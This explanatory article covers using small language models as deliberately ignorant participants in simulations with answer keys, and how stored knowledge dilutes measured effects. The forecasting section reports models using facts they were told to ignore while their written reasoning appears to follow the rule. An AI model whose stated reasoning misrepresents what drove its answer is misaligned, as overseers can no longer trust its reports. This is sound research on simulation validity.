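# Small language models as deliberately ignorant participants in simulations with known correct answers

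## What is a deliberately ignorant participant?

A deliberately ignorant participant is a language model that researchers choose to play a person in an experiment because it does not know the answers to the questions they will ask it. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of writing, and one model can play many people. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice in survey research, where a single model answers a questionnaire as a thousand different respondents at low cost. Education researchers do something similar with simulated pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies on real pupils take time and money, need consent and lose participants along the way.

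The participant in such an experiment is a language model playing a person. Many of the tasks have a known answer, meaning a correct answer that the experimenter uses to score the participants. Ignorance matters in these tasks because a model playing a puzzled twelve-year-old may have been trained on the correct answers.

### A hundred questions, answered twice

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a new kind of written advice helps people judge factual claims. She writes 100 questions with two options each and looks up the correct answers. She uses language models as the readers and gives each one a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a particular person would, such as a retired bus driver or a ten-year-old pupil. Each reader answers all 100 questions alone, then receives advice that recommends one option and gives reasons, and then answers again. She designs the advice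 to recommend the right option on 80 questions and the wrong one on 20. The reader's first score is its closed-book baseline, which is its accuracy without any help or source text. A reader that guesses will get about 50 questions right.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice run the same sequence on human volunteers and call it a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, volunteers read a profile of someone, made a binary prediction about that person, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. Tests of AI teachers use a similar sequence. *EducationQ* (2025) scores a teaching model by how much a simulated student's accuracy changes between a pre-test and a post-test.

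The experimenter needs the answer key to tell whether advice has corrected a reader or only persuaded them. Suppose two readers both start with a score of 50 and change 25 answers after the advice. One corrects 20 wrong answers and gives up 5 right ones, finishing on 65. The other corrects 15 and gives up 10, finishing on 55. Without the key, the experimenter would see only that each reader changed 25 answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the standard terms for errors in responding to advice, which are over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Both definitions depend on what is correct, so an experimenter can't measure either one on a question of taste.

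Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, built an experiment with real people around this distinction. Volunteers took a ten-question quiz, with two options per question, while chatting with a persuader, either a human with a cash incentive or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers chose the option Claude argued for 67.5% of the time. We can't tell from that rate alone whether Claude helped them, but with the answer key we can split it into 88.6% when Claude argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. The 88.6% still overstates Claude's influence, because some people would have picked the right answer without help, so Liu and colleagues also had 180 people take the quiz alone.

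Simulated readers make that last difficulty much worse. An experimenter can only write a key for questions with established answers, and those answers tend to be on the web, where models get most of their training text, so a model may have already learned them. If she uses a very capable model as the reader, it might score 96 before any advice arrives, leaving only four questions on which advice could help. The model will also reject most of the wrong advice because it has already learned the right answers, which will make it appear to have excellent judgment. She might conclude that reasoned advice lets people catch an adviser's mistakes, when the people she meant to simulate would have been fooled.

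Competence leakage is the general term for a participant showing knowledge or skill beyond what its role allows. Lee and colleagues use the narrower term "knowledge leakage" for the bias that arises when a simulated response includes knowledge the real user could not have. Yuan and colleagues describe a "competence paradox", in which a model trained to be broadly capable has to behave like a learner who knows only part of the subject. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), which proposes a different way of simulating students, describes how a capable model playing a weak student solves the problem anyway or inserts an error at a step where the real learner would not have failed. Across a sample, leakage can appear as hyper-accuracy, meaning that simulated participants are right more often than the people they represent.

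*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) described the problem early, under the heading "Knowledge Boundary". Wang and colleagues wrote that an ideal simulation should replicate what people know, but that a model trained on the web knows far more than an average person. In their example, a researcher wants to simulate how viewers choose among films they know nothing about. The model may already know what the films contain and choose on that basis, which real viewers could not do. Wang and colleagues left open how to constrain a model's use of knowledge that the simulated user lacks. Leakage is harder to notice in film choice, which has no answer key, than in the hundred-question experiment, where a suspiciously high closed-book baseline reveals it.

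### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A model can get an answer from its prompt or from its weights. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, including the persona, the question, the advice and any source document. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. When a fact recurs in that text, training changes the weights so that the model can reproduce the fact even if the prompt contains only the question. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it can reproduce the fact in this way.

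*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) collects estimates that models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters would have room for roughly two to four gigabytes of facts. Models of almost any size can store frequently mentioned facts, but only large models can store rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that across 16 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, factual recall rose linearly with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in size improved recall by about the same amount. Models from the Llama family consistently did better than this trend and models from the Gemma and Qwen families did worse, so an experimenter cannot tell how ignorant a model is from its parameter count alone.

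Obscure topics also don't stay obscure to language models. For three years, Li has asked new models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest run by the Linux user group at Li's university. In May 2024, GPT-4o was right that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

A model can be made ignorant in several ways, and an experimenter should not trust them all equally. True ignorance means that the answer is neither stored in the model nor present in the text it receives. Simulated ignorance means that the model has the answer but is instructed to act as if it did not. Both terms come from research on forecasting. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe two ways of testing a model's predictions. A model is truly ignorant of an event's outcome if its training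 text ends before the outcome occurred. If a researcher asks a model trained on later text to predict the 2024 US presidential election using only knowledge from before January 2023, the ignorance is simulated. The experimenter with the hundred questions relies on simulated ignorance whenever she uses a capable model and writes in its persona prompt that the reader has never studied the subject.

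She could also impose ignorance by withholding text. If her questions concern a short story, she can show the story to the adviser but not to the readers. This creates an information gap, a difference in what she has shown two agents, and she can use the same capable model for both. A capability gap, by contrast, is a difference in stored knowledge and reasoning skill, like that between a large adviser model and a small reader model. Withholding the story makes the readers truly ignorant only if their model did not learn the story or an account of it in training, which rules out famous stories.

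A wrong answer also does not prove that a model is ignorant. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of tested facts missing from storage fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering directly, and 11 to 12% even when they reasoned first. A participant that has stored a fact but can't recall it could miss a question at baseline, then answer correctly after a hint triggers recall. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the advice had taught it the fact.

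### Facts, reasoning and role-keeping

A simulation can avoid relying on instructions to forget by casting a small model, one that is weak by the standards of its time. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve a single user. As of 2025, it counts most models below ten billion parameters as small. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) sets the range at 1 to 12 billion, with some stretching to about 20 billion. For simulated participants, "small" now usually means up to about ten billion parameters.

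A small model lacks facts, reasoning skill and the ability to keep to a role, so an experimenter who wants only the missing facts gets all three deficits. The missing facts bring the closed-book baseline down towards 50, as she hoped. But a model that reasons poorly may be unable to follow a four-step argument, in which case good advice fails for a reason unrelated to the advice. And a model that cannot keep to a role may stop answering as a retired bus driver by question 30, or start answering in a format that her scoring program cannot read. Wang and colleagues list role-playing as a challenge separate from the knowledge boundary, and note that even large models struggle with roles that people seldom discuss on the web.

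A teaching experiment gives a glimpse of how the deficits interact. In *SLATE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simulated learners took a test, studied a set of AI-made slides and took the test again. The questions were puzzles about languages with almost no presence on the web, which were meant to leave every learner equally short of facts. The main learner, a model with eight billion parameters, scored 23.8% before the slides and 29.3% after the best of ten slide sets. Of four learners given the same slides, three gained 4 to 5 points, while the smallest, with three billion parameters, dropped from 14.6% to 13.1%. This is weak evidence that the smallest model was unable to use the lesson, since the drop is small and comes from one model.

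*Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model can be weak at a task and still follow instructions well enough to take part. The researchers looked for student models that follow instructions well but solve problems badly, and chose four with one to two billion parameters. They then ranked 26 other models by how much their guidance raised the students' accuracy over three rounds. The best teacher raised it by about ten points. The students were used to measure the other models' teaching and don't represent any particular kind of person.

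Li distinguishes factual knowledge from procedural skill (reasoning, parsing and following instructions) and gives a reason to expect the separation between them to grow. Better training keeps increasing the procedural skill of models of a given size, but across 100 open models with different release dates, Li found no detectable rise in factual capacity at a given size. If that pattern holds, next year's small models will stay in role better than this year's and know about as little. They will also be better at working out answers they never stored, which is a problem for any question that can be answered by reasoning.

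### The case for small models and the case against

The main argument for small models is that their ignorance is real. A model cannot reveal an answer it never stored, whatever the prompt and however long the conversation, so the experimenter does not have to rely on an instruction to forget. Small models are also cheap. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the cost of serving a model with seven billion parameters at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost of serving one with 70 to 175 billion. This difference matters in large simulations. If a thousand readers each answer 100 questions twice, one at a time, the simulation needs 200,000 calls to the model. Many small models also have open weights, which anyone can download, so a researcher can keep the exact version she used, rerun the experiment years later, look inside the model for traces of the answer, or retrain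 it on material of her choosing.

However, small models are also incompetent in ways that most of the people they represent are not. An adult who has never heard of a subject can still follow an argument about it, notice when the adviser contradicts himself, and remember her own occupation from one question to the next. If a small model fails to benefit from advice, either the advice or the model may be at fault, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Success is just as hard to interpret. In the hundred-question experiment, a small model that accepts every recommendation without weighing any arguments will still improve from 50 to 80, because the adviser is right 80 times.

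## How does a participant that already knows the answer spoil the experiment?

Help can't improve an answer that a participant already had right, so each known answer shrinks the effect the experimenter wants to measure. We can calculate the size of this reduction with a little algebra.

### How known answers shrink an effect

Let k be the share of questions whose answers the participant knows, and assume it gets these right with or without help. On the remaining questions, let b be its accuracy without help and t its accuracy with help. Its overall accuracy is k + (1 − k)b without help and k + (1 − k)t with help. The measured effect is the difference, (1 − k)(t − b).

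In the hundred-question experiment, readers who guess at first and then follow all the advice go from b = 0.5 to t = 0.8. If they know none of the answers, the experimenter measures a gain of 30 points. If they already know 90 of the answers, they guess on the other ten, get five right and score 95. The advice raises those five to eight, so they finish on 98. The measured gain is now only 3 points, although the advice is just as good for anyone who needs it.

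A smaller effect also takes more questions to detect. The table's last column gives the number of questions needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, if readers answer separate sets of questions with and without help.

| Share known (k) | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Measured effect | Questions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
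| 0 | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 36 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 97 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 280 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 585 |

Detecting an effect one tenth the size would normally take a hundred times as many questions. Here it takes about sixteen times as many, because scores close to 100% vary less by chance. That factor falls to about twelve if the same readers answer the same questions before and after the advice.

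Adding more simulated readers does not solve the problem. A thousand readers played by one model share one set of stored facts, so they will mostly know the same 90 answers, and still only the other ten questions can show an effect. The experimenter also cannot safely recover the full effect by dividing her result by 1 − k. She would first have to estimate k from data, and when k is 0.9, the division multiplies any error in her result by ten. The ten remaining questions are also likely to be the most obscure ones, where advice may work better or worse than on the others.

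Dilution can even reverse the ranking of two kinds of advice. Suppose one kind raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on questions whose answers the reader hasn't learned, and a better kind raises it from 50% to 80%. If the experimenter tests the weaker advice on a reader that has learned none of the answers and the better advice on one that has learned 90% of them, she will measure gains of 10 points and 3 points, and pick the weaker advice. This could easily happen to a team that switches to a newer model halfway through a project.

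### Why a bad adviser looks harmless

The same formula applies when the adviser does harm. Suppose a misleading adviser lowers readers' accuracy on unknown questions from 50% to 20%. If the readers know none of the answers, the experimenter sees a loss of 30 points. If they know 90% of the answers, their score falls only from 95% to 92%, and she may decide that the adviser is safe enough to release. Underrating good advice would lose her a useful tool, but this mistake is more dangerous because it may let the adviser mislead real people.

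Prior knowledge also distorts measures of reliance. In the hundred-question experiment, a reader that knows none of the answers and follows every recommendation accepts all 20 wrong ones. A reader that knows 90% of the answers and follows the adviser on the rest accepts only two of the 20, if the answers it knows are spread evenly across the right and wrong recommendations. It also agrees with all 80 correct recommendations, so it appears to be good at judging advice, even though it follows the adviser blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer.

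This assumes that the participant never abandons an answer it knows. If it gives up a fraction a of its known answers when the adviser speaks, the measured effect becomes (1 − k)(t − b) − ka. With k at 0.9, giving up one known answer in thirty would cancel the 3-point gain. The experimenter would conclude that good advice is useless, even though it helped on the questions the participant couldn't already answer.

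### Two early simulations of crowds

In some of the first attempts to repeat human experiments on language models, the models already knew the answers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) repeated four classic studies on the OpenAI models of the time, changing the title and surname in the prompt to create different participants. One of the four concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median guess of a large group is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses. In Francis Galton's example from 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was off by 9 pounds, less than 1%, even though the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

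Aher and colleagues asked simulated people ten general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. They took five from a 2013 study of 52 people, including one about the number of bones in an adult's body, and wrote the other five themselves. With three of the models (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the median guess was exactly right and the middle half of the guesses were identical. Most of the simulated people even gave the exact melting point of aluminium, 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". Larger models had behaved more like people in the other three studies, on bargaining, grammar and obedience, but in this one they behaved, if anything, less like people.

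This crowd cannot show the wisdom of crowds because it has no errors to average out. In the formula, k is close to 1, so any aid to judgment would appear to do almost nothing. Writing new questions stopped the models from copying answers out of the 2013 study, but it did not fix the problem, because a model can learn the same kind of fact from many other texts.

Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be truthful had caused the distortion, since earlier GPT models did not seem to have it. Those models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The prompts gave the participants names but did not ask the models to simulate ignorance, which forecasting researchers later did, so the result shows only what models do by default. Aher and colleagues warned that a science tutor would work less well if it assumed that every student knew aluminium's melting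 point. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, and the girl in it divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour to get 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

A second crowd experiment is harder to interpret. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used language models to repeat a 2019 study of 1,120 self-identified Democrats and Republicans. These people estimated politically charged quantities such as the unemployment rate, saw the average estimate from others in their own party, and revised their answers. The two parties erred by different amounts, but both moved towards the truth. In the simulation, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-33B played the partisans. Each group had 35 agents, and each agent saw the average estimate of four others from its party. The agents answered eight questions over three rounds, and the researchers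 ran the procedure twelve times.

The most human-like results came from ChatGPT when it played characters with detailed life stories and did not reason step by step. Discussion reduced the groups' error by 7.59% of the true value, compared with 33.16% for people. The gap between the parties was 5.23% of the true value, compared with 33.35% for people. Both effects were in the same direction as in people but less than a quarter as large.

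Dilution would produce a pattern like this, since a crowd that already knows the figures has little error to reduce and little room for bias. Chuang and colleagues point to the personas and the reasoning prompts instead, and one of their results suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation. When the prompt described ChatGPT only as a typical Democrat or Republican, the party gap was 22 to 25% of the true value, in the opposite direction from the human gap. A model that recited the correct figure in both roles would have shown no gap. To measure how much dilution contributed, we would need to know which of the eight figures ChatGPT had memorized.

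### When the participant recognises the experiment

A model can lack the answer to a question and still have been trained on text about the experiment the question comes from. If it recognises a famous experiment, it might imitate the published result, which would create or inflate an effect. This problem is separate from dilution, which always shrinks an effect. Psychologists have the same worry about human participants and call the cues that reveal a study's purpose "demand characteristics". In a 1959 report by the psychologist Martin Orne, the effect of interest appeared only among volunteers who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

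*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) estimates how often models can recognise the simulations they are put in. It collected 576 simulated social experiments from 350 papers, showed the agents' instructions to six frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked the models to infer what each experiment was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas, and about 95% for experiments on dividing money, many of which appear in economics textbooks.

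The rate was 50.8% in an earlier pilot on 39 papers, which used models such as GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of papers, so some of the rise may come from differences between the experiments. A direct question also prompts the model to look for a hidden purpose, and a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while playing a participant.

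The researchers' reruns of five published simulations are more informative because they show how the agents behaved. One concerned social balance, psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that friendships and hostilities settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a shared enemy. In the original design, three agents learned from the prompt who was friends with whom, and all six models identified the theory behind it. Balanced patterns made up 60.7% of outcomes, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the agents instead had to work out the relationships from conversation, the balanced share fell to 34.4%.

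However, hiding the relationships also made the task harder. An agent that misjudges who its friend's enemies are may fail to reach a balanced pattern even if it is inclined towards one. The researchers therefore tested some of the changes in steps. Adding live interaction alone made almost no difference, but when they concealed the purpose, the share of balanced patterns was 26 points lower than in the original. This suggests that recognizing the experiment accounts for a good part of the result.

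*The PIMMUR Principles* also covers a simulation much like an advice experiment. Researchers showed agents a multiple-choice question along with the number of other agents who had picked each option, then recorded how often they switched answers. When a round-table discussion replaced the vote counts, the odds of switching fell by a factor of about 1.5. The models may have recognized the vote counts from well-known conformity experiments, or a tally may simply be more persuasive than a conversation. Replacing the counts would remove either effect, so the rerun can't show how much each contributed.

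A model can also spoil a study by recognizing questions that have no correct answer. *It Knew Too Much* examines how models respond to a World Values Survey measure of trust in other people. Their responses correlated strongly with the published results for different language communities. The models also cited those results and related research without being asked. Small changes to the task could strengthen the correlation or nearly remove it.

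A survey respondent in Sweden would report how far she trusts people, but a model simulating her can repeat the published average for Swedes. The averages therefore serve as an answer key, even though no individual answer is right or wrong. *It Knew Too Much* concludes that matching known results provides no evidence that a model would match people on a new question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) goes further, arguing that models fundamentally cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data. Contamination alone does not establish this stronger claim, but it does mean that old experiments can't settle the question and that researchers have to run new ones on both people and models.

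### Recognising a study without reproducing it

Models mostly do poorly on famous experiments, which suggests that recognizing a study isn't enough to make them act out its published results. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt twelve classic studies published between 1946 and 2007 and ran ten models through them, using as many simulated participants as the originals had people. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The average was 0.397, and the best combination of model and persona reached 0.531. The models did worst on strategic games, averaging 0.343, even though these are among the best-known experiments in the set.

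Liu and colleagues then tested recognition directly on two of the twelve studies. In the first, by Joshua Knobe, people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The second is the trust game, in which a player sends any amount of money to a stranger, who receives a multiple of it and may send some back. The researchers paraphrased the materials in one version and removed identifying names in another, then ran four models on every version. The score on Knobe's study fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with paraphrasing and to 0.916 without the names. The trust game score fell from 0.352 to 0.321 with paraphrasing and to 0.345 without the names. The exact wording therefore mattered little, but anyone who has read about the trust game could still recognise it after either change.

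The researchers also asked two models to identify the studies. DeepSeek V3.2 named the source of Knobe's study every time and GPT-OSS-120b did so in 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. They named the source of the trust game in 95% and 65% of runs, respectively, but both scored poorly on it, at 0.293 and 0.353. In these cases, naming a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result.

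This is a useful counterexample to the simplest version of the recognition worry, but it rests on only four combinations of model and study. Naming the source is also a demanding test, because GPT-OSS-120b may have learned that people treat harmful side effects as intentional without connecting the idea to Knobe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cover only part of the set and that earlier exposure could still affect the answers in other ways.

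They also argue that any remaining exposure would raise the models' scores, so the true gap between models and people can only be larger than the one they measured. This holds only when knowledge makes a model behave more like people, and on factual questions it does the opposite. One of the twelve studies, by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, tests anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. A model that knows the quantity doesn't need to estimate it, so its knowledge would weaken the anchoring effect and lower its score. The low scores are good evidence that recognising a study does not guarantee replicating it, but stored knowledge could still be causing some of the failures.

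Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, compared how well models predict the results of social experiments with how well they reproduce them. They built 30 simulations from classic experiments and gave eight models two tasks in each. In the first, the model read a description of the experiment and predicted which way the intervention would change the outcome. In the second, it played the participants, who saw only their local surroundings and not the paper's title or the expected result. The score is the share of runs that matched the direction of the human study minus the share that went in the opposite direction. All eight models scored higher at predicting than at simulating. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 and 0.453, and the weakest scored 0.533 and 0.140.

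In one of the experiments, a comment starts with either no votes or one upvote, and readers vote on it in turn. The model correctly predicted that an initial upvote would attract more upvotes. But when it played the readers, all twelve upvoted the comment regardless of its starting score, so the initial upvote could not make a difference. Known answers create a similar ceiling, but this one came from agreeableness. The human result was attainable in these simulations, since those run on fixed decision rules that GLM-5.3 wrote for the participants scored 0.853.

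The researchers also tried revealing the expected result to GLM-5.3. Historical material about the classic studies barely changed the model's score, which was 0.413. Showing the model its own prediction raised the score to 0.520, though this increase could be due to chance. Rewording the general role-playing instructions had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593. This is fairly direct evidence that a participant shown the expected result will not automatically act it out, but it comes from a single model and does not rule out a moderate effect.

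Another limit of *Bias Cascade* is that a correct prediction does not prove that the model recognized the study, since it may have predicted the effect by reasoning about people. *Bias Cascade* also judges each simulation against the direction of the effect in one original study, whose participants may differ from the simulated ones.

For experiments with known answers, the more important difference is how many steps separate what a model knows from what it does. Most of the outcomes in *Bias Cascade* emerge from a group, often over several rounds, and an agent that knows punishment raises contributions to a shared fund still has to work out how much to contribute now. Zheng and colleagues found that the simulations matched human results less well when more steps lay between the intervention and the outcome. A factual question has no such steps, since a model that has stored aluminium's melting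 point only has to state it. Even if the experimenter with the hundred questions disguises her study so well that no model recognises it, she will measure only a tenth of the effect if her readers have stored 90 of the answers.

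## Can a capable model be told to ignore a fact it knows?

The simplest way to handle a model that knows 90 of the 100 answers is to tell it to act as if it didn't. Forecasting researchers hope this works because waiting for events is a slow way to test a model's predictions. They would rather ask about past events and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Li and colleagues, tests whether a model given this instruction forecasts as it would if it didn't know the outcome.

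### Forecasting events that have already happened

Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus (the paper's data section says 470). They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when all of the outcomes were still unknown. According to the models' stated training cutoffs, every model could have learned the outcomes of 201 questions, and none could have learned those of the other 276. The models therefore had to simulate ignorance on those 201 questions and were truly ignorant on the rest.

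Each model answered with a probability, which the researchers graded with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 67% chance that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. No country did, so it scored 0.67², or about 0.45. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, it answered 100% and scored 0. Its reasoning cited approvals by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which it was supposed to know nothing about.

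The gap between simulated and true ignorance is the average Brier score on the newer questions minus the average on the older ones. If the instruction worked perfectly and both sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero. A positive gap means the models did better on questions whose outcomes they were supposed to ignore.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap. As a rough illustration, suppose a reader in the hundred-question experiment scores 95 without the instruction and would score 50 if it were truly ignorant. Closing 48% of that gap would lower its score to only about 73.

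The effect also varied by subject, with the instruction closing 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of widely reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. They did not test this directly, but if it's true, the instruction works best on obscure facts, which a participant is least likely to know anyway.

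The problem mostly didn't show in the models' written reasoning. The researchers asked the models to reason step by step and used GPT-4o to check the reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff. More than 98% of the reasoning on the older questions had no such references, yet the gap remained. Human annotators checked a sample of 36 and agreed with GPT-4o on 94%.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to predict whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, started from a rough estimate of 10 to 20%, and settled on 4%. There was no ceasefire. Nothing in the quoted reasoning breaks the rule, and a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could also have answered 4%. Leakage like this can be detected only over many questions, when the forecasts are consistently too good.

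The three models trained to reason at length before answering had an average gap of 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised these averages slightly, to 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think reasoning training rewards models both for reaching the right answer and for writing reasoning that appears to follow the rules. That may be so, but comparing three models with six can't rule out other explanations, such as the reasoning models having learned more of the outcomes.

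### Were the later questions simply harder?

The gap could also appear without leakage if the newer events were harder to predict. The most convincing evidence against this comes from questions about the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's runs to around the end of the year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek is not a better forecaster in general, since it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose answers neither model could know (0.23 against 0.21). Question difficulty can't explain this reversal, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

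Li and colleagues also tracked the two models' Brier scores over time. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If events had become less predictable, both models should have got worse at the same time.

The last check used human forecasters. In the first two weeks after each question opened, the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a difference of 0.13 for the models. That figure is about twice the gaps reported for models given the instruction, so it probably comes from runs without the instruction. But even the smaller gap of 0.064 is almost six times the human difference.

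Some of the newer questions may not have been unknown to the models. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model's training text can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. One of Li and colleagues' examples of true ignorance asks whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. When they put it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, its reasoning referred to a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. Wrongly counting such questions as unknown would make the models look better on the newer questions, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

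### Direct questions and their consequences

Instructions to ignore a fact work much better when a question asks for that fact directly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to adopt an earlier knowledge cutoff and counted how often this changed their answers. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who was US president at the cutoff, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer but did not appear in the question. One of these questions set the cutoff at 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The correct answer was 2020, the scheduled year, but a model that used its knowledge of the pandemic would say 2021.

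A capable model told that it has never studied medicine may avoid naming a disease but still choose the treatment that the disease requires. This is a problem because experiments rarely test a fact in only one form.

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, which seems to contradict the forecasting result. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, while two models without reasoning training scored between 12 and 20%. The scoring may partly explain the discrepancy. The models chose between two answers, one that fit the real outcome and one that fit the earlier cutoff, and succeeded by switching to the second. A model can use what it learned about why the Olympics moved to 2021 to work out that it's supposed to say 2020. Reasoning helps with this inference, but the inference still relies on the fact the model was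 told to forget.

A forecaster who has to give a probability can't use the shortcut of picking an answer it knows to be wrong. The shortcut would also ruin the hundred-question experiment, because a reader that always used it would score 0, while an ignorant reader would score about 50.

Better wording can improve the results. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff before answering and then recall a relevant fact and its date. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. The additions raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. The model had dated all of these events correctly without a cutoff, so its remaining errors came from failing to set aside what it knew.

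However, the correct answer was "no" in all of these tests, so a prompt that merely made the model deny more events would also have scored well. The benefit was incomplete on questions about consequences, where Llama's success rate rose from 39.0% to 58.6%. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score on the historical events to 82.2%, but cut GPT-4o's success rate on the questions about consequences from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that lengthy reasoning brings up the later events that the model is supposed to ignore.

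### Facts the character could not have heard

It is hard to tell from a forecast which fact influenced it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, made leakage easier to trace by putting the forbidden fact in the prompt. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' name for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

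In each scene, a model plays a character while reading a record of everything that happens, including things the character can't perceive. For example, two mechanics say in Spanish, which the character doesn't understand, that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said.

A character might mention a warehouse by chance, so Zhang wrote each of the 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden object and its location. Net use is the share of replies that mention their own version's fact minus the share that mention the other version's. If 70% mention their own version's fact and 3% mention the other's, net use is 67 percentage points. A guess made without using the hidden fact is equally likely to match either version, so guesses cancel out.

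Zhang also checked for other explanations. In some scenes the character had a working translator or could hear the speech clearly, which showed whether the model would use the fact when allowed to. Separate questions tested whether the model could translate the sentence and whether it understood what the character could perceive. When noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies matched the hidden fact. Human annotators labelled 790 replies and almost always agreed with the scoring program.

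Across 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 66.7 points for speech in a foreign language and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Ten of the 11 models each correctly said, in at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes, that the character couldn't understand the speech, but net use on the correctly judged scenes was still 68.4 points. In one reply, a character complained that it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot from the speech.

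The hidden facts also affected what the characters did. Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search. Changing the hidden location from one place to the other raised the share of characters choosing the new one by 49 to 63 percentage points. This part of the study is closest to the hundred-question experiment, in which readers also choose between two options.

The newest proprietary models did much better. The table shows net use, in percentage points, when the companion asked directly what was said.

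| Model | Foreign speech | Inaudible speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
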